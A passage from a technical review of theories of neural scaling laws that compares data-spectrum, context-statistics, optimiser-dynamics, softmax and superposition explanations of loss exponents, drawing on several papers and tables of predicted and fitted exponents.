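In this model the power law in the loss has to come from the data. If all features have the same variance, there is no scaling law. A power law in the data also has a limited range. Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels contain 3,072 numbers each, so their covariance matrix has only 3,072 eigenvalues, and a linear model of the pixels cannot fit more directions than that. Maloney and colleagues found that nonlinear functions of the pixels add more directions and extend the power law, which they consider an essential role of nonlinearity in neural networks.

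Even then, the loss levels off once N or D exceeds n, the number of hidden features. Experiments on language models have not shown this plateau. If the model applied to Chinchilla, n would have to be well above the 1.4 trillion tokens Chinchilla was trained on. A low-dimensional manifold can have such a large n, because n is the number of functions on the manifold rather than the number of directions along it. A circle has one dimension, but infinitely many sine waves of different frequencies fit on it.

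### The role of width in the spectral theories

Width still limits the network in Maloney and colleagues' model. N is both the width of its single hidden layer and the number of trained parameters, and a wider layer lowers the loss because the readout can distinguish more directions in the data. The random features also overlap, much like the random embeddings that Enoch and Dohmatob studied. The spectral theories therefore differ from the theory of strong superposition in their explanation of how quickly the loss falls with width. The width exponent in the spectral theories is α, which depends on the eigenvalues, whereas under strong superposition it is about 1 for a wide range of data.

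The two differ most clearly when all features are equally common and equally strong. The spectral model then has no power law, but Guo and colleagues found that the loss of their toy networks fell as 1/m. This is because the toy networks' ReLU removes interference between sparse features, which the spectral model's linear readout cannot do.

A covariance matrix contains no direct information about sparsity. A strong feature that appears once in a thousand inputs can have the same variance as a weak one that is always present. The covariance spectrum can be enough to predict the loss of a linear readout on dense data, but not the loss of a network that takes advantage of sparsity.

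Sous and Winer showed that sparsity can change an exponent even when the readout is linear. In their model, feature i is present with probability i^(−a), and its squared strength when present is i^(−b), so its variance is i^(−(a+b)). If the model can fit the first K features, the tail sum of the variances gives

α_N = a + b − 1.

If a is 1 or less, α_D equals α_N, as in the dense case. If a is above 1, some features are so rare that they never occur in the training data, and the network cannot learn them however large it is. As in the quantization model, D examples cover features up to a rank of about D^(1/a). The tail sum gives α_D = (a + b − 1)/a, which is smaller than α_N. For a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, α_N is 1 and α_D is 0.67. With b = 0, the exponents are the same as in the quantization model.

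Sous and Winer cite the work of Hoffmann and colleagues as a sign that the two exponents can differ in practice. The published exponents differ in the direction their model predicts. But the corrected exponents are equal within the error, which fits better with the dense model or a sparse model in which a is at most about 1. Token frequencies have an exponent close to 1, which puts them at that boundary.

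### A possible origin of power laws in data

The spectral theories assume that natural data have a power-law structure. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) proposes an explanation for this structure based on percolation theory, the study of clusters formed by random connections.

Brill represents each possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions, and connects two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right output for both. Two similar chess positions might be connected, for example, but a request for a sonnet needs a different function. Brill treats the connections as random because the format of the inputs has no particular relation to the structure of the task. The model has to learn a separate function for each cluster of connected points.

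If connections are rare, all the clusters are small. Above a critical density, one giant cluster contains a fixed share of the grid, and learning means fitting one function on a single manifold, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. At the critical density, there are clusters of every size. The number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2) if the grid has at least six dimensions, and Brill treats these clusters as the quanta of the quantization model. The manifold theory and the quantization model are then two regimes of the same model.

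Brill derives a frequency exponent a of 2 at the critical density and an intrinsic dimension d of 4 for each large cluster. Both a − 1 and 4/d then equal 1, which is the predicted exponent for the network's effective degrees of freedom. Brill leaves open how these degrees of freedom relate to the number of parameters, so α_N cannot test the prediction directly. The data exponent can be compared without such a conversion. Brill's formula gives 0.5, compared with 0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

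The value of 2 for a is also doubtful. Brill takes a cluster's rank to be proportional to the share of grid points in clusters of size s or more, which falls as s^(−1/2). But a cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large, which falls as s^(−3/2). Cluster size then falls with rank i only as i^(−2/3). This makes the frequency exponent less than 1, so the tail sum no longer gives a power law. The model still helps in thinking about when data split into separate skills, but its numerical predictions are unreliable.

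### Usable context grows with data

According to *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), it was still unclear how theories of this kind carry over to language models. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the data exponent α_D from two statistics of the training text, without fitting any parameter to the loss curve they wanted to explain.

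On this view, more data lets a model use more of the preceding text. The most recent token strongly affects the next one, and a model can learn this effect from little data. A name that appeared 50 tokens earlier may also help predict the next token, but its effect is weaker, so a model needs many more examples to distinguish it from chance.

The first statistic describes how much context helps. Let H_t be the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous t tokens, which is the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only those t tokens. H_t falls towards a floor H_∞ as t increases. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that

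H_t − H_∞ ∝ t^(−γ),

so γ measures how quickly the benefit of additional context is used up.

The second statistic describes how strongly distant tokens are related. For every pair of tokens, a matrix contains the frequency with which the second occurs exactly t positions after the first, minus the frequency expected if the two were independent. The matrix's largest singular value measures the strength of the most prominent pattern at distance t. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that this strength falls as t^(−β).

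The data exponent then follows in three steps. A dataset of D tokens gives only an estimate of the matrix, with a random error proportional to D^(−1/2). A pattern at distance t stands out from this error only if t^(−β) is larger than about D^(−1/2), which requires D to be larger than about t^(2β). The greatest distance at which D tokens reveal a pattern is therefore

t* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

Suppose now that the model uses the tokens within this distance well and gains nothing from earlier ones. Its loss is then close to H_t*, and so

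reducible loss ∝ (t*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)), which gives α_D = γ / (2β).

For example, with β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, ten times as much data extends the usable context by a factor of 3.7. The reducible loss falls to 3.7^(−0.325), or 65%, of its previous value.

The derivation depends on the model learning quickly within the usable context. If the errors there shrink with a smaller exponent δ, they dominate the loss, and α_D equals δ instead. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to happen in shallow networks and kernel methods, including the linear models with fixed features described above, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with context length. Architecture therefore affects whether the formula applies, but among architectures that learn fast enough, it should change only the constant in front of the power law.

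### Predicted and fitted exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both statistics on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens. Most long contexts are too rare to obtain γ by counting, so they estimated it from how the loss of well-trained models depended on the number of preceding tokens. This loss is never below H_t, and for short contexts it had nearly stopped falling at the largest amounts of data. GPT-2-style transformers, LLaMA-style transformers and Mamba, an architecture without attention, gave consistent values of γ, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

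For the loss curves, they trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text and fitted the slope to the first points of the curve. The ranges for the fitted exponents are 95% confidence intervals, and the other uncertainties are standard errors:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
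| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted α_D, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted α_D, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Fitted α_D, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | |

The predictions are close to the fitted values and correctly show a steeper curve for TinyStories. The TinyStories curve flattens as more points enter the fit, and the theory predicts flattening once the usable context approaches the longest context the model can process. The WikiText result is a weaker test because its γ comes from only three context lengths and the uncertainty in β would have allowed a wide range of exponents.

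These exponents are not comparable with the Chinchilla value of 0.37, because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their power laws for γ and α_D to the loss itself, without subtracting a floor. The derivation concerns the reducible loss, but their test is still valid because a floor lowers both slopes in the same way. If the loss at D tokens is H_t*, its slope on a log-log plot is still the slope of H_t divided by 2β.

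The theory also predicts the loss curve for each context length. The most distant token should begin to lower the loss at context length t when D reaches about t^(2β), and the loss should level off at a value proportional to t^(−γ). Dividing D by t^(2β) and multiplying the loss by t^γ should therefore make the curves for all context lengths coincide. For the GPT-2-style models, the curves did coincide on both datasets, and the match became visibly worse when β was set outside its measured range. This is stronger evidence than the slopes alone, because two exponents measured on the text align all the curves.

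The LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories were an exception, because their curves matched best with a β between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured range. A β of 0.65 would imply an α_D of 0.25, but the overall loss of these models still agreed with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

They also checked the assumption of fast learning. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its final value faster than D^(−γ/(2β)), as the theory requires. But they had to estimate these final values, and chose the ones that made each curve as straight as possible on a log-log plot. An estimate that is too high would make the decay look too fast.

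Even with the largest datasets in these experiments, models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current language models can process more than 100,000. In WikiText, the correlations fall at a different rate beyond a distance of about 32 tokens. If the theory is right, the data exponent should change once the usable context exceeds that distance, so the measured value may not hold for much larger datasets of the same kind of text.

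The theory does not predict how loss depends on width. Cagnetta and colleagues chose to study loss limited by data, and they checked whether larger models would do better. A model of about 98 million parameters was enough for TinyStories, and they tried models of up to 600 million on WikiText. Their formula for α_D is therefore compatible with weak or strong superposition, and with any value of the width exponent α_m.

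This view competes with the quantization model's explanation of the data exponent. For the quantization model to produce exponents of 0.185 and 0.141, the frequencies of quanta would have to follow power laws with exponents of 1.23 and 1.16. Nobody has measured those frequencies in these texts, but it is simple to count how often two tokens occur a given distance apart.

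## The view that the exponent comes from training dynamics

Capacity explanations describe how well a network of a given size could do after complete training, but developers stop before then. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, if they divide compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the data term makes up nearly half of the reducible loss. A larger network would not remove that half. Because language models usually see each token only once, this part of the loss could come from too few examples or too few training steps. Several theories attribute it to too few steps, on the grounds that training slows down in a regular way, so the loss follows a power law while the network still has unused capacity.

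### Gradient descent on a bigram table

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied a case where neither capacity nor data is a limit. Their model is an unrestricted bigram table with one row for each of n tokens. Enoch and Dohmatob later restricted this table to a given width. Every training step uses the whole text, so the gradient has no sampling noise. The table starts at zero, and the loss is the squared error.

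Each row learns independently of the others. An error in row i adds to the loss only when token i occurs, so the gradient for that row is proportional to the token's frequency p_i. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the row's remaining error by 1 − ηp_i. A rate above 2/p_1 would make the error in the most frequent token's row grow at every step, so Kunstner and Bach use 1/p_1. After T steps, the fraction of the error that remains in row i is

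(1 − p_i/p_1)^T = (1 − i^(−a))^T ≈ e^(−T i^(−a)).

The row therefore hardly changes until T is about i^a. With a = 1.5, the hundredth token takes about 1,000 steps and the ten-thousandth about a million. The most frequent token determines the learning rate for the whole table, and at that rate the rows for rare tokens change very slowly.

After T steps, the model has learned the rows up to a rank of about T^(1/a). Kunstner and Bach assume that the probabilities of the possible next tokens have the same shape in every row once sorted. Each unlearned row then adds to the loss in proportion to its token's frequency, and the tail sum gives, for a above 1,

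excess loss ∝ (T^(1/a))^(−(a−1)) = T^(−(1−1/a)),

where the excess loss is measured from the best possible table. The exponent is the same as the quantization model's data exponent, (a − 1)/a, but the cause is different. The rare tokens are present in the data at every step, and the table has room for them. Their gradients are just too small.

At a = 1, close to the value for text, the excess loss falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of T instead of following a power law. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formula for the rows gives about 50 steps to halve the excess loss, 5,500 to reduce it to a tenth and 35,000 to reduce it to a hundredth. The number of steps needed to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size at a = 1. It grows only as n^a if a is below 1 and does not depend on vocabulary size if a is above 1, so Zipf's law is the worst case for gradient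 descent.

The earlier paper *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), by Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, also derives a power law in training time from a power law in the data, specifically in the eigenvalues of the data's covariance. Kunstner and Bach point out that it belongs to a group of theories that assume an exponent above 1 for the eigenvalues, which excludes Zipf's law.

### The effect of the optimiser

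Developers mostly train language models with Adam or a variant of it, and rarely with plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the gradient for each parameter so that all parameters move at similar speeds. Theorists often replace Adam with sign descent, a simpler method that moves every parameter by the same amount η at each step and uses the gradient only to choose the direction.

In the bigram table, sign descent moves the entries for rare tokens as fast as those for common ones. But an entry that has reached its target keeps jumping back and forth across it, with an error of about η/2. For the largest entries to reach their targets in T steps, η must be proportional to 1/T. The total squared error across the n entries of a row is then about nη²/4, which is proportional to n/T², so the number of steps needed to reach a given error grows only as √n.

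For 50,000 tokens that follow Zipf's law, Kunstner and Bach's formula gives about 260 steps for sign descent to reduce the excess loss to a tenth and 870 to reduce it to a hundredth. Gradient descent needs about 20 times as many steps for the first target and 40 times as many for the second. When a is above 1, sign descent loses this advantage for large enough vocabularies, because gradient descent needs a fixed number of steps for any vocabulary size n, while sign descent still needs a number proportional to √n.

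Kunstner and Bach tested the theory with a bigram model of 32,000 tokens from OpenWebText. Gradient descent and sign descent both came close to their predicted curves, and the number of steps grew with vocabulary size as expected. With the same data and model, the excess loss falls logarithmically under gradient descent and roughly as T^(−2) under sign descent, if each run uses the best η for its length. This is strong evidence that token frequencies alone cannot determine a training exponent. The theory does not cover momentum or the noise from small batches, and it uses squared error rather than the loss used to train language models.

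### Skills that compete for the same parameters

The bigram table has separate parameters for each token, but in most neural networks many skills depend on the same parameters. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found that this can make a network learn skills one after another. They trained a network with Adam on two sparse parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, not the ten times as long expected if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. Rapid progress on the rarer task began when the network had finished learning the more frequent one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

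They reproduced it in a model that represents each skill by a random direction in parameter space. The level of a skill is the distance the parameters have moved in its direction. Under gradient descent, skills with perpendicular directions do not affect each other, and each takes time proportional to 1/p_i to learn. Under sign descent, a frequent skill slows the learning of a rare one because it contributes most of the gradient for almost every parameter and so determines almost all the signs. Once the network has learned the frequent skill, the rare one determines the signs and advances at full speed, since the size of the gradient makes no difference.

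The competition arises only if skills share parameters. In a small example with four components of very different importance, sign descent learned all four at the same pace when each had its own parameter. When Liu and colleagues rotated the parameters so that each affected all four components, sign descent learned the components one by one. The bigram table corresponds to the version without sharing.

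If the frequencies of successive skills differ greatly, each skill takes about the same time to learn. The number learned is then proportional to T, and the tail sum gives

reducible loss ∝ T^(−(a−1)).

The exponent for training steps is now a − 1, the same as the quantization model's parameter exponent α_N, so the model no longer conflicts with the nearly equal exponents of the corrected Chinchilla fit. But the assumption about the frequencies is doubtful, because in a power law the skills ranked 100 and 101 are almost equally common. Liu and colleagues found that the clear sequence of separate steps appeared only for steep frequency profiles and for the first few skills.

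They also trained real networks on multitask sparse parity with several settings of Adam. For the best settings, the exponent for training steps mostly lay between the value for independent learning, (a − 1)/a, and the value for strictly sequential learning, a − 1. The parameter exponent, α_N, also depended on the settings. One setting gave a consistently lower α_N than Adam's default, although all networks trained for 100,000 steps. An exponent measured by varying network size can therefore partly reflect how well the optimiser trains networks of different sizes.

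At a = 1, both the quantization model and its sequential version predict an α_N of 0, because the tail sum is no longer a power law. If skills are distributed like tokens, this disagrees with the measured value of about 0.35. Liu and colleagues found that their model of skill directions did better when it had more skills than dimensions, which forced the directions to overlap. With 1,000 skills and a = 1, the model's loss fell with an exponent of about 0.34.

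The match with Chinchilla may be a coincidence. The quantization model predicts an exponent of 0 only for an infinite list of skills. If a network stores only the most frequent of 1,000 skills, the total frequency of the missing ones falls with an average exponent of 0.37 as the number stored grows from 10 to 250. Liu and colleagues observed their power law below 250 dimensions. The short list could therefore explain the whole slope without overlapping directions.

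### Why softmax slows training

In the theories described so far, the power law depends on some skills or tokens being much rarer than others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, obtained a power law without that assumption. They studied a single layer like the last layer of a language model, which gives each possible token a score, called a logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities proportional to e^logit.

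Their experiments use two such layers with 32 inputs and 128 outputs. One layer, the teacher, has fixed random weights. The other, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities from an unlimited supply of random inputs. The student has as many weights as the teacher, so it has the capacity to reach a loss of zero. The inputs and the teacher's weights are Gaussian and contain no power law.

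The standard deviation of the teacher's logits, β*, determines how peaked its probabilities are. When β* is small, all outputs are about equally likely, and when it is large, one output usually has almost all the probability. The student's loss fell quickly, roughly exponentially, when β* was small. When β* was large, the loss followed a power law whose exponent approached a fixed value as β* increased.

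To explain this, Liu and colleagues assume that the student's logits are already proportional to the teacher's and that only their standard deviation, β, still has to grow. Suppose that the two highest logits for some input differ by βΔ. The student then gives the second output e^(−βΔ) times the probability of the first. If the teacher is almost certain of the first output, the student's loss on that input is about

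ln(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

This is negligible if the gap Δ is much larger than 1/β. If every input had the same gap, the loss would therefore fall exponentially as β grew. But gaps vary, and some inputs are near-ties, as when "dog" and "cat" are almost equally likely to follow "my favourite pet is a". If gaps close to zero are no rarer than slightly larger ones, the fraction of inputs with a gap below 1/β is proportional to 1/β. These inputs cause most of the loss, and so

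L ≈ c/β,

where c depends on how common near-ties are.

The rest follows from the gradient. Its size is −dL/dβ = c/β², and gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to it:

dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β².

It follows that β³ grows in proportion to τ, which gives

β ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3).

Here τ, which Liu and colleagues call dynamic time, is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. It is proportional to T if the learning rate is constant.

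Halving the loss requires doubling β, which takes eight times as long. Doubling β also cuts the gradient to a quarter, so the gradient shrinks faster than the loss. Changing the data may alter the constant c, but the exponent stays at 1/3 as long as the probabilities are peaked and there are enough near-ties.

The law holds only while β is well below β*. Liu and colleagues' expression for the loss at large β and β* simplifies to

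L ≈ (c/β) (1 − β/β*)²,

and the last factor is close to 1 only if β is a small fraction of β*. The lower limit for β is about √(2 ln n), or 3.1 for 128 outputs. Below that, the student's own probabilities are not yet peaked.

### Tests of the one-third law

Liu and colleagues first checked the two steps of the derivation numerically. At β* = 100, the loss fell as β^(−1.15) and the gradient as β^(−2.26), compared with predictions of β^(−1) and β^(−2). Together, the measured exponents imply that the loss falls as τ^(−0.35), close to the predicted τ^(−1/3), because the two deviations largely cancel.

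In actual training with Adam and the best constant learning rate, the loss followed the one-third law, and β grew as the 0.38 power of training time. Students that started with randomly oriented weights deviated from the law at first but followed it later. The law also held with a changing learning rate when Liu and colleagues plotted the loss against dynamic time.

One result does not fit the derivation. When Liu and colleagues added weight decay, β almost stopped growing, but the loss still fell with an exponent of about 1/3. They conclude that the improvement came from changes in the direction of the weights. They suggest that the gradient also shrinks as a power law in those directions, but they have not solved this case.

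A control experiment removed the softmax and trained the student to match the logits directly with squared error. The loss then fell exponentially for inputs that varied equally in all directions. It followed a power law only if the eigenvalues of the input covariance also followed one, with an exponent a above 1, and the training exponent was then (a − 1)/a, the same form as in the bigram table. With the softmax, the exponent was about 1/3 for both kinds of input. This strongly supports the claim that the softmax and the log-probability loss can together cause a power law even when the data has none.

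To apply the theory to language models, Liu and colleagues had to estimate how peaked next-token probabilities are. According to the original Chinchilla fit, the entropy of text is at most 1.69 nats per token. Independent Gaussian logits with this entropy would have a standard deviation of 6.87. This is above the lower limit of 4.55 for the vocabulary size they assumed, so they conclude that language is peaked enough for the theory to apply.

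But with these numbers, the power law could hold over at most a very narrow range, because β grows by a factor of only 1.5 between 4.55 and 6.87. Even at 4.55, the factor (1 − β/β*)² is 0.11, when it should be close to 1. The estimate is rough, since real logits are not independent Gaussians and some contexts determine the next token far more than others. The average entropy is therefore weak support for applying the derivation to language, and the loss curves matter more.

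Liu and colleagues evaluated saved checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 2 million tokens of web text. For each model they fitted

L = c_τ / τ^(α_τ) + constant,

where the constant contains the floor and the loss due to the model's size. In the later part of training, the fitted exponents α_τ were very close to 1/3. After Liu and colleagues subtracted the constants, the curves for all four sizes coincided, which suggests that unfinished training adds the same amount to the loss at every size. OLMo 2 models, another openly available family, behaved similarly.

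The standard deviation of the Pythia models' logits first grew with an exponent close to 1/3 and then levelled off, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. The student with weight decay behaved similarly, and the Pythia models were also trained with considerable weight decay. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the stage of training that the derivation does not cover. The fit also uses a separate constant for each model, and changing that constant would change the exponent.

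A law for training time becomes a law for data if each step uses new text. Liu and Gore argue that the number of tokens is roughly proportional to dynamic time in well-tuned runs, which gives an α_D of 1/3. The corrected Chinchilla value of 0.366 is within two standard errors of 1/3. The one-third law does not explain Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.76 for unfinished training, which is more than twice as high.

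Liu and Gore conclude that the number of steps may limit training more than the amount of unique text does. If so, more passes over a sufficiently varied dataset should keep lowering the loss. The quantization model instead predicts that extra passes won't lower the loss on rare skills, because repeating text adds no new examples of them.

### Superposition and the speed of training

Capacity can also affect how fast a network learns. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen and colleagues compared training with and without superposition on the same kind of task. The inputs contain 1,024 sparse features with frequencies p_i ∝ i^(−a), and one is active per input on average. A teacher multiplies feature i by i^(−b), so a larger b makes rare features matter less. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output, with squared error as the loss.

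To create superposition, Chen and colleagues gave the student a hidden vector with m dimensions, where m is less than 1,024. A fixed random matrix compresses the input to m dimensions, a trained m × m matrix processes it, and the transpose of the random matrix expands the result to the input's original size. The output then passes through a ReLU with trained biases. The student without superposition has one dimension for each feature and no compression, biases or ReLU.

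Without superposition, the student learns the features in order of frequency, up to a rank of about T^(1/a), like the rows of the bigram table. Each missing feature adds an amount proportional to i^(−a) × (i^(−b))² to the loss, and the tail sum gives a training exponent of

(a + 2b − 1) / a.

With b = 0, this is the bigram result again. The measured exponents closely matched the formula.

With superposition, the exponent was about 1 in the middle of training at widths of 128, 256 and 512, whatever the values of a and b. Superposition made the largest difference at a = 1.1 and b = 0, where the exponent without it was only 0.09. Chen and colleagues describe this as a more than tenfold acceleration, which is the ratio of the exponents rather than of the training times. Halving the loss multiplies the training time by about 2,000 when the exponent is 0.09, but only by 2 when it is 1. The faster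 decline ends when a narrow student reaches a plateau set by its width.

The decline is probably faster because compression mixes the features. Each entry of the trained matrix receives gradients from both frequent and rare features, so the student improves on all of them at once. At one point in training, the student without superposition had learned only about 400 features, while the compressed student had made progress on all 1,024. Training the embeddings instead of keeping them fixed hardly changed the exponent, which was between 0.99 and 1.08 for the three widths.

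Nobody has explained why the exponent is 1. Chen and colleagues solved a linear version of the student in which the random embedding gives every entry of the trained matrix the same learning rate. This explains the uniform progress, but a single rate gives exponential decay, not a power law. The exponent of 1 appeared only when the student had a ReLU and biases. The student without superposition had neither, so comparing the two students does not separate the effect of the ReLU and biases from that of superposition. A wide student with a ReLU and biases would be a better control.

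Superposition may also fail to speed up training on some data. The formula for the student without superposition gives an exponent above 1 whenever b is above 0.5, and Chen and colleagues tested only values of b up to 0.5. For frequencies that fall linearly with rank, they calculated an exponent of 2 without superposition. If superposition always gave an exponent of 1, it would slow training in these cases.

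Chen and colleagues also measured the loss on the final plateau for widths from 32 to 512, with a = 1.1 and b = 0. It fell with a width exponent α_m of 1.30 ± 0.01. They consider this roughly consistent with the 1/m law for strong superposition, although the difference from 1 is far larger than the error. Much of the difference could come from the small number of features, because with only 1,024 the smallest possible mean squared overlap falls with an average exponent of 1.24 over these widths.

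Each training step uses compute proportional to m², so with a fixed amount of compute, a wider student trains for fewer steps. Chen and colleagues found that the best width grew only as about the 0.27 power of compute. A student wider than the best width has a lower plateau, but its training ends too far above that plateau for it to benefit from the extra capacity.

The training exponent of 1 is well above the 1/3 that Liu and colleagues found in language models. The two results are compatible because the toy student minimises squared error and has no softmax. If unfinished training causes both kinds of error in a language model, the part that falls as τ^(−1/3) would eventually dominate the part that falls as 1/τ. Late in training, the loss would then follow the slower law even if superposition had sped up the learning of rare features.

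## Does the exponent change when the data change?

The accounts make different predictions for what happens when only the data change. If the loss comes from missing features, or from gradient descent learning rare features slowly, the scaling exponent should change with the frequency exponent a. If it comes from interference or the softmax, the scaling exponent should stay the same over a wide range of feature frequencies.

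### The predicted exponents

| Account | Resource | a = 1 | a = 1.2 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored features: a − 1 | width | no power law | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Overlapping features: the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1) | width | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient descent on a bigram table: 1 − 1/a | training steps | no power law | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Softmax learning peaked distributions: 1/3 | training time | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

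Only exponents for the same resource are comparable. For a typical family of language models, dividing a width exponent by about 2.5 gives the parameter exponent. The quantization model's exponent, a − 1, is already a parameter exponent, so it needs no conversion.

The two width accounts differ most near a = 1. At a = 1.2, doubling the width removes 13% of the reducible loss if the network stores features separately and 50% if they overlap. Above 1.5 both exponents rise with a, so only the size of the exponent could distinguish the two accounts there. The exponent of 4 at a = 3 is an extrapolation, because Liu and colleagues trained their toy networks only up to a = 2.

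The two accounts of training time give the same exponent at a = 1.5, so an experiment at that value could not distinguish them. Raising a from 1.2 to 3 should quadruple the bigram table's exponent and leave the softmax exponent unchanged.

### Tokens have an exponent near 1

Natural text lies at the edge of the table where the accounts' predictions differ most. Enoch and Dohmatob measured token exponents of 0.935 in WikiText-2 and 0.944 in OpenWebText. If tokens are the features, the stored-features account predicts no true power law for either dataset.

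With a finite vocabulary, the total frequency of the missing tokens still falls as width grows. For 50,257 tokens and a = 0.944, the local exponent is 0.20 at a width of 640 and 0.35 at a width of 3,584. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of both widths, but the measured width exponent is about 0.88. Counting capacity in parameters does not explain the measured exponent either, because even a model with 70 million parameters has over a thousand for every token in the vocabulary, which is probably enough to leave none out.

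Defenders of the account can reply that quanta are skills, not tokens, and that predicting the same token may take different skills in different contexts. Frequencies do depend on what one counts. For example, 10 billion tokens of web text contain about 130 million distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the frequencies of these pairs follow a power law whose slope changes partway down the ranking.

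The reply is reasonable, but it makes the account much harder to test. Nobody can list the quanta of language, so a has to be inferred from the loss curve it was supposed to explain. Any positive exponent implies some a, so no single loss curve can contradict the theory. The relation between the parameter and data exponents remains testable, and the corrected Chinchilla fit is inconsistent with it. The other test is to change the data.

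The overlapping-features account also uses tokens as a stand-in for features, but this is less risky because the account does not depend on their exact frequencies.

### Random walks on graphs

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on data that contain no power law. They generated the data by random walks on a graph, where each step moves to a random neighbour of the current node. Each node is a token, and the transformer has to predict the next one. The next node depends only on the current one, so the task amounts to learning a bigram table.

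The main graph used by Barkeshli and colleagues has 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges placed at random, so each node has about 13 neighbours on average. All nodes are roughly equally common, and so are all transitions. The transformers had two layers and trained on each example once. For each setting, the researchers tried 14 learning rates and three random initialisations, and kept the best result. They then fitted the loss against the number of parameters at each fixed amount of data, and against the amount of data at each fixed model size, with a separate loss floor for each fit.

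The loss still followed a power law, with an average parameter exponent α_N of 1.03 and an average data exponent α_D of 0.75. An exponential curve with the same number of constants had a mean squared error about 7 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data.

The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data do not. The stored-features account cannot explain this result if the features are nodes or transitions. When all features are equally common, the missing share falls linearly as the network stores more features, reaching zero when it has stored them all. Barkeshli and colleagues leave open the possibility that power laws develop in the network's internal activations, which they did not measure.

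They also made the data more like language in several steps. First they built a bigram model from web text, keeping the 33 million pairs that occurred more than five times. Then they generated text with small transformers that they had trained on the same source, and finally they used the web text itself. The averages were as follows, with standard deviations across the separate fits:

| Training data | Parameter exponent α_N | Data exponent α_D | Approximate width exponent α_m |
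|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.68 ± 0.02 | 1.3 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 ± 0.13 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 1.7 |
| Graph of that size, unequal transitions | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 1.5 |
| Language bigrams | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 1.3 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.7 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.6 |
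| Web text | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.41 ± 0.09 | 0.6 |

The last column is converted from α_N. These two-layer transformers use the same matrix for input and output tokens, so one with a vocabulary of n tokens and width m has about nm + 24m² parameters. Between widths of 128 and 4,096, the parameter count grows on average as the 1.9 power of width for a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and as the 1.3 power for 50,257.

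The exponents depend on the data, but not in the way the frequency theories predict. Nodes have roughly equal frequencies in both the smaller and the larger random graph, yet α_N is 50% higher for the larger graph. Barkeshli and colleagues also tried a graph in which a few nodes have very many neighbours, so that node frequencies follow a power law with a ≈ 0.5. The results were similar to those for graphs with equal frequencies, though the power law in the number of parameters was slightly less clean.

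The steps towards language are more informative, because α_N falls by half over the last four rows while token frequencies hardly change. A bigram model reproduces the token frequencies of its source almost exactly, apart from the effect of dropping rare pairs, and a trained transformer should come close. Something other than token frequency must therefore cause the fall. The obvious candidate is context, because only the current token helps to predict the next one in bigram data, while earlier tokens also help in the other three sets. Nearly all of the fall comes with the step from bigrams to the one-layer transformer. α_N does not decrease between the two-layer transformer's text and real text, although Barkeshli and colleagues describe a steady decrease as the data become more complex.

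This supports the defence that quanta are not tokens, but it does not test the quantization model, which made no prediction here that could have failed. It also shows a limit of the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, which derives α_D from the growth of usable context. In a random walk, the current node is the only useful context, so their mechanism cannot operate, yet a power law still appears.

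The results are also hard to reconcile with a fixed width exponent, since the values in the last column range from 0.6 to 1.7. Geometry explains part of the excess over 1, because with only 8,192 tokens the smallest possible mean squared overlap falls with an average exponent of 1.2 over these widths. It does not explain the result for web text, where the exponent is well below 1. The small depth of the models is not an obvious explanation either, because if errors due to depth add to those due to width, they should raise the fitted floor without changing the exponent.

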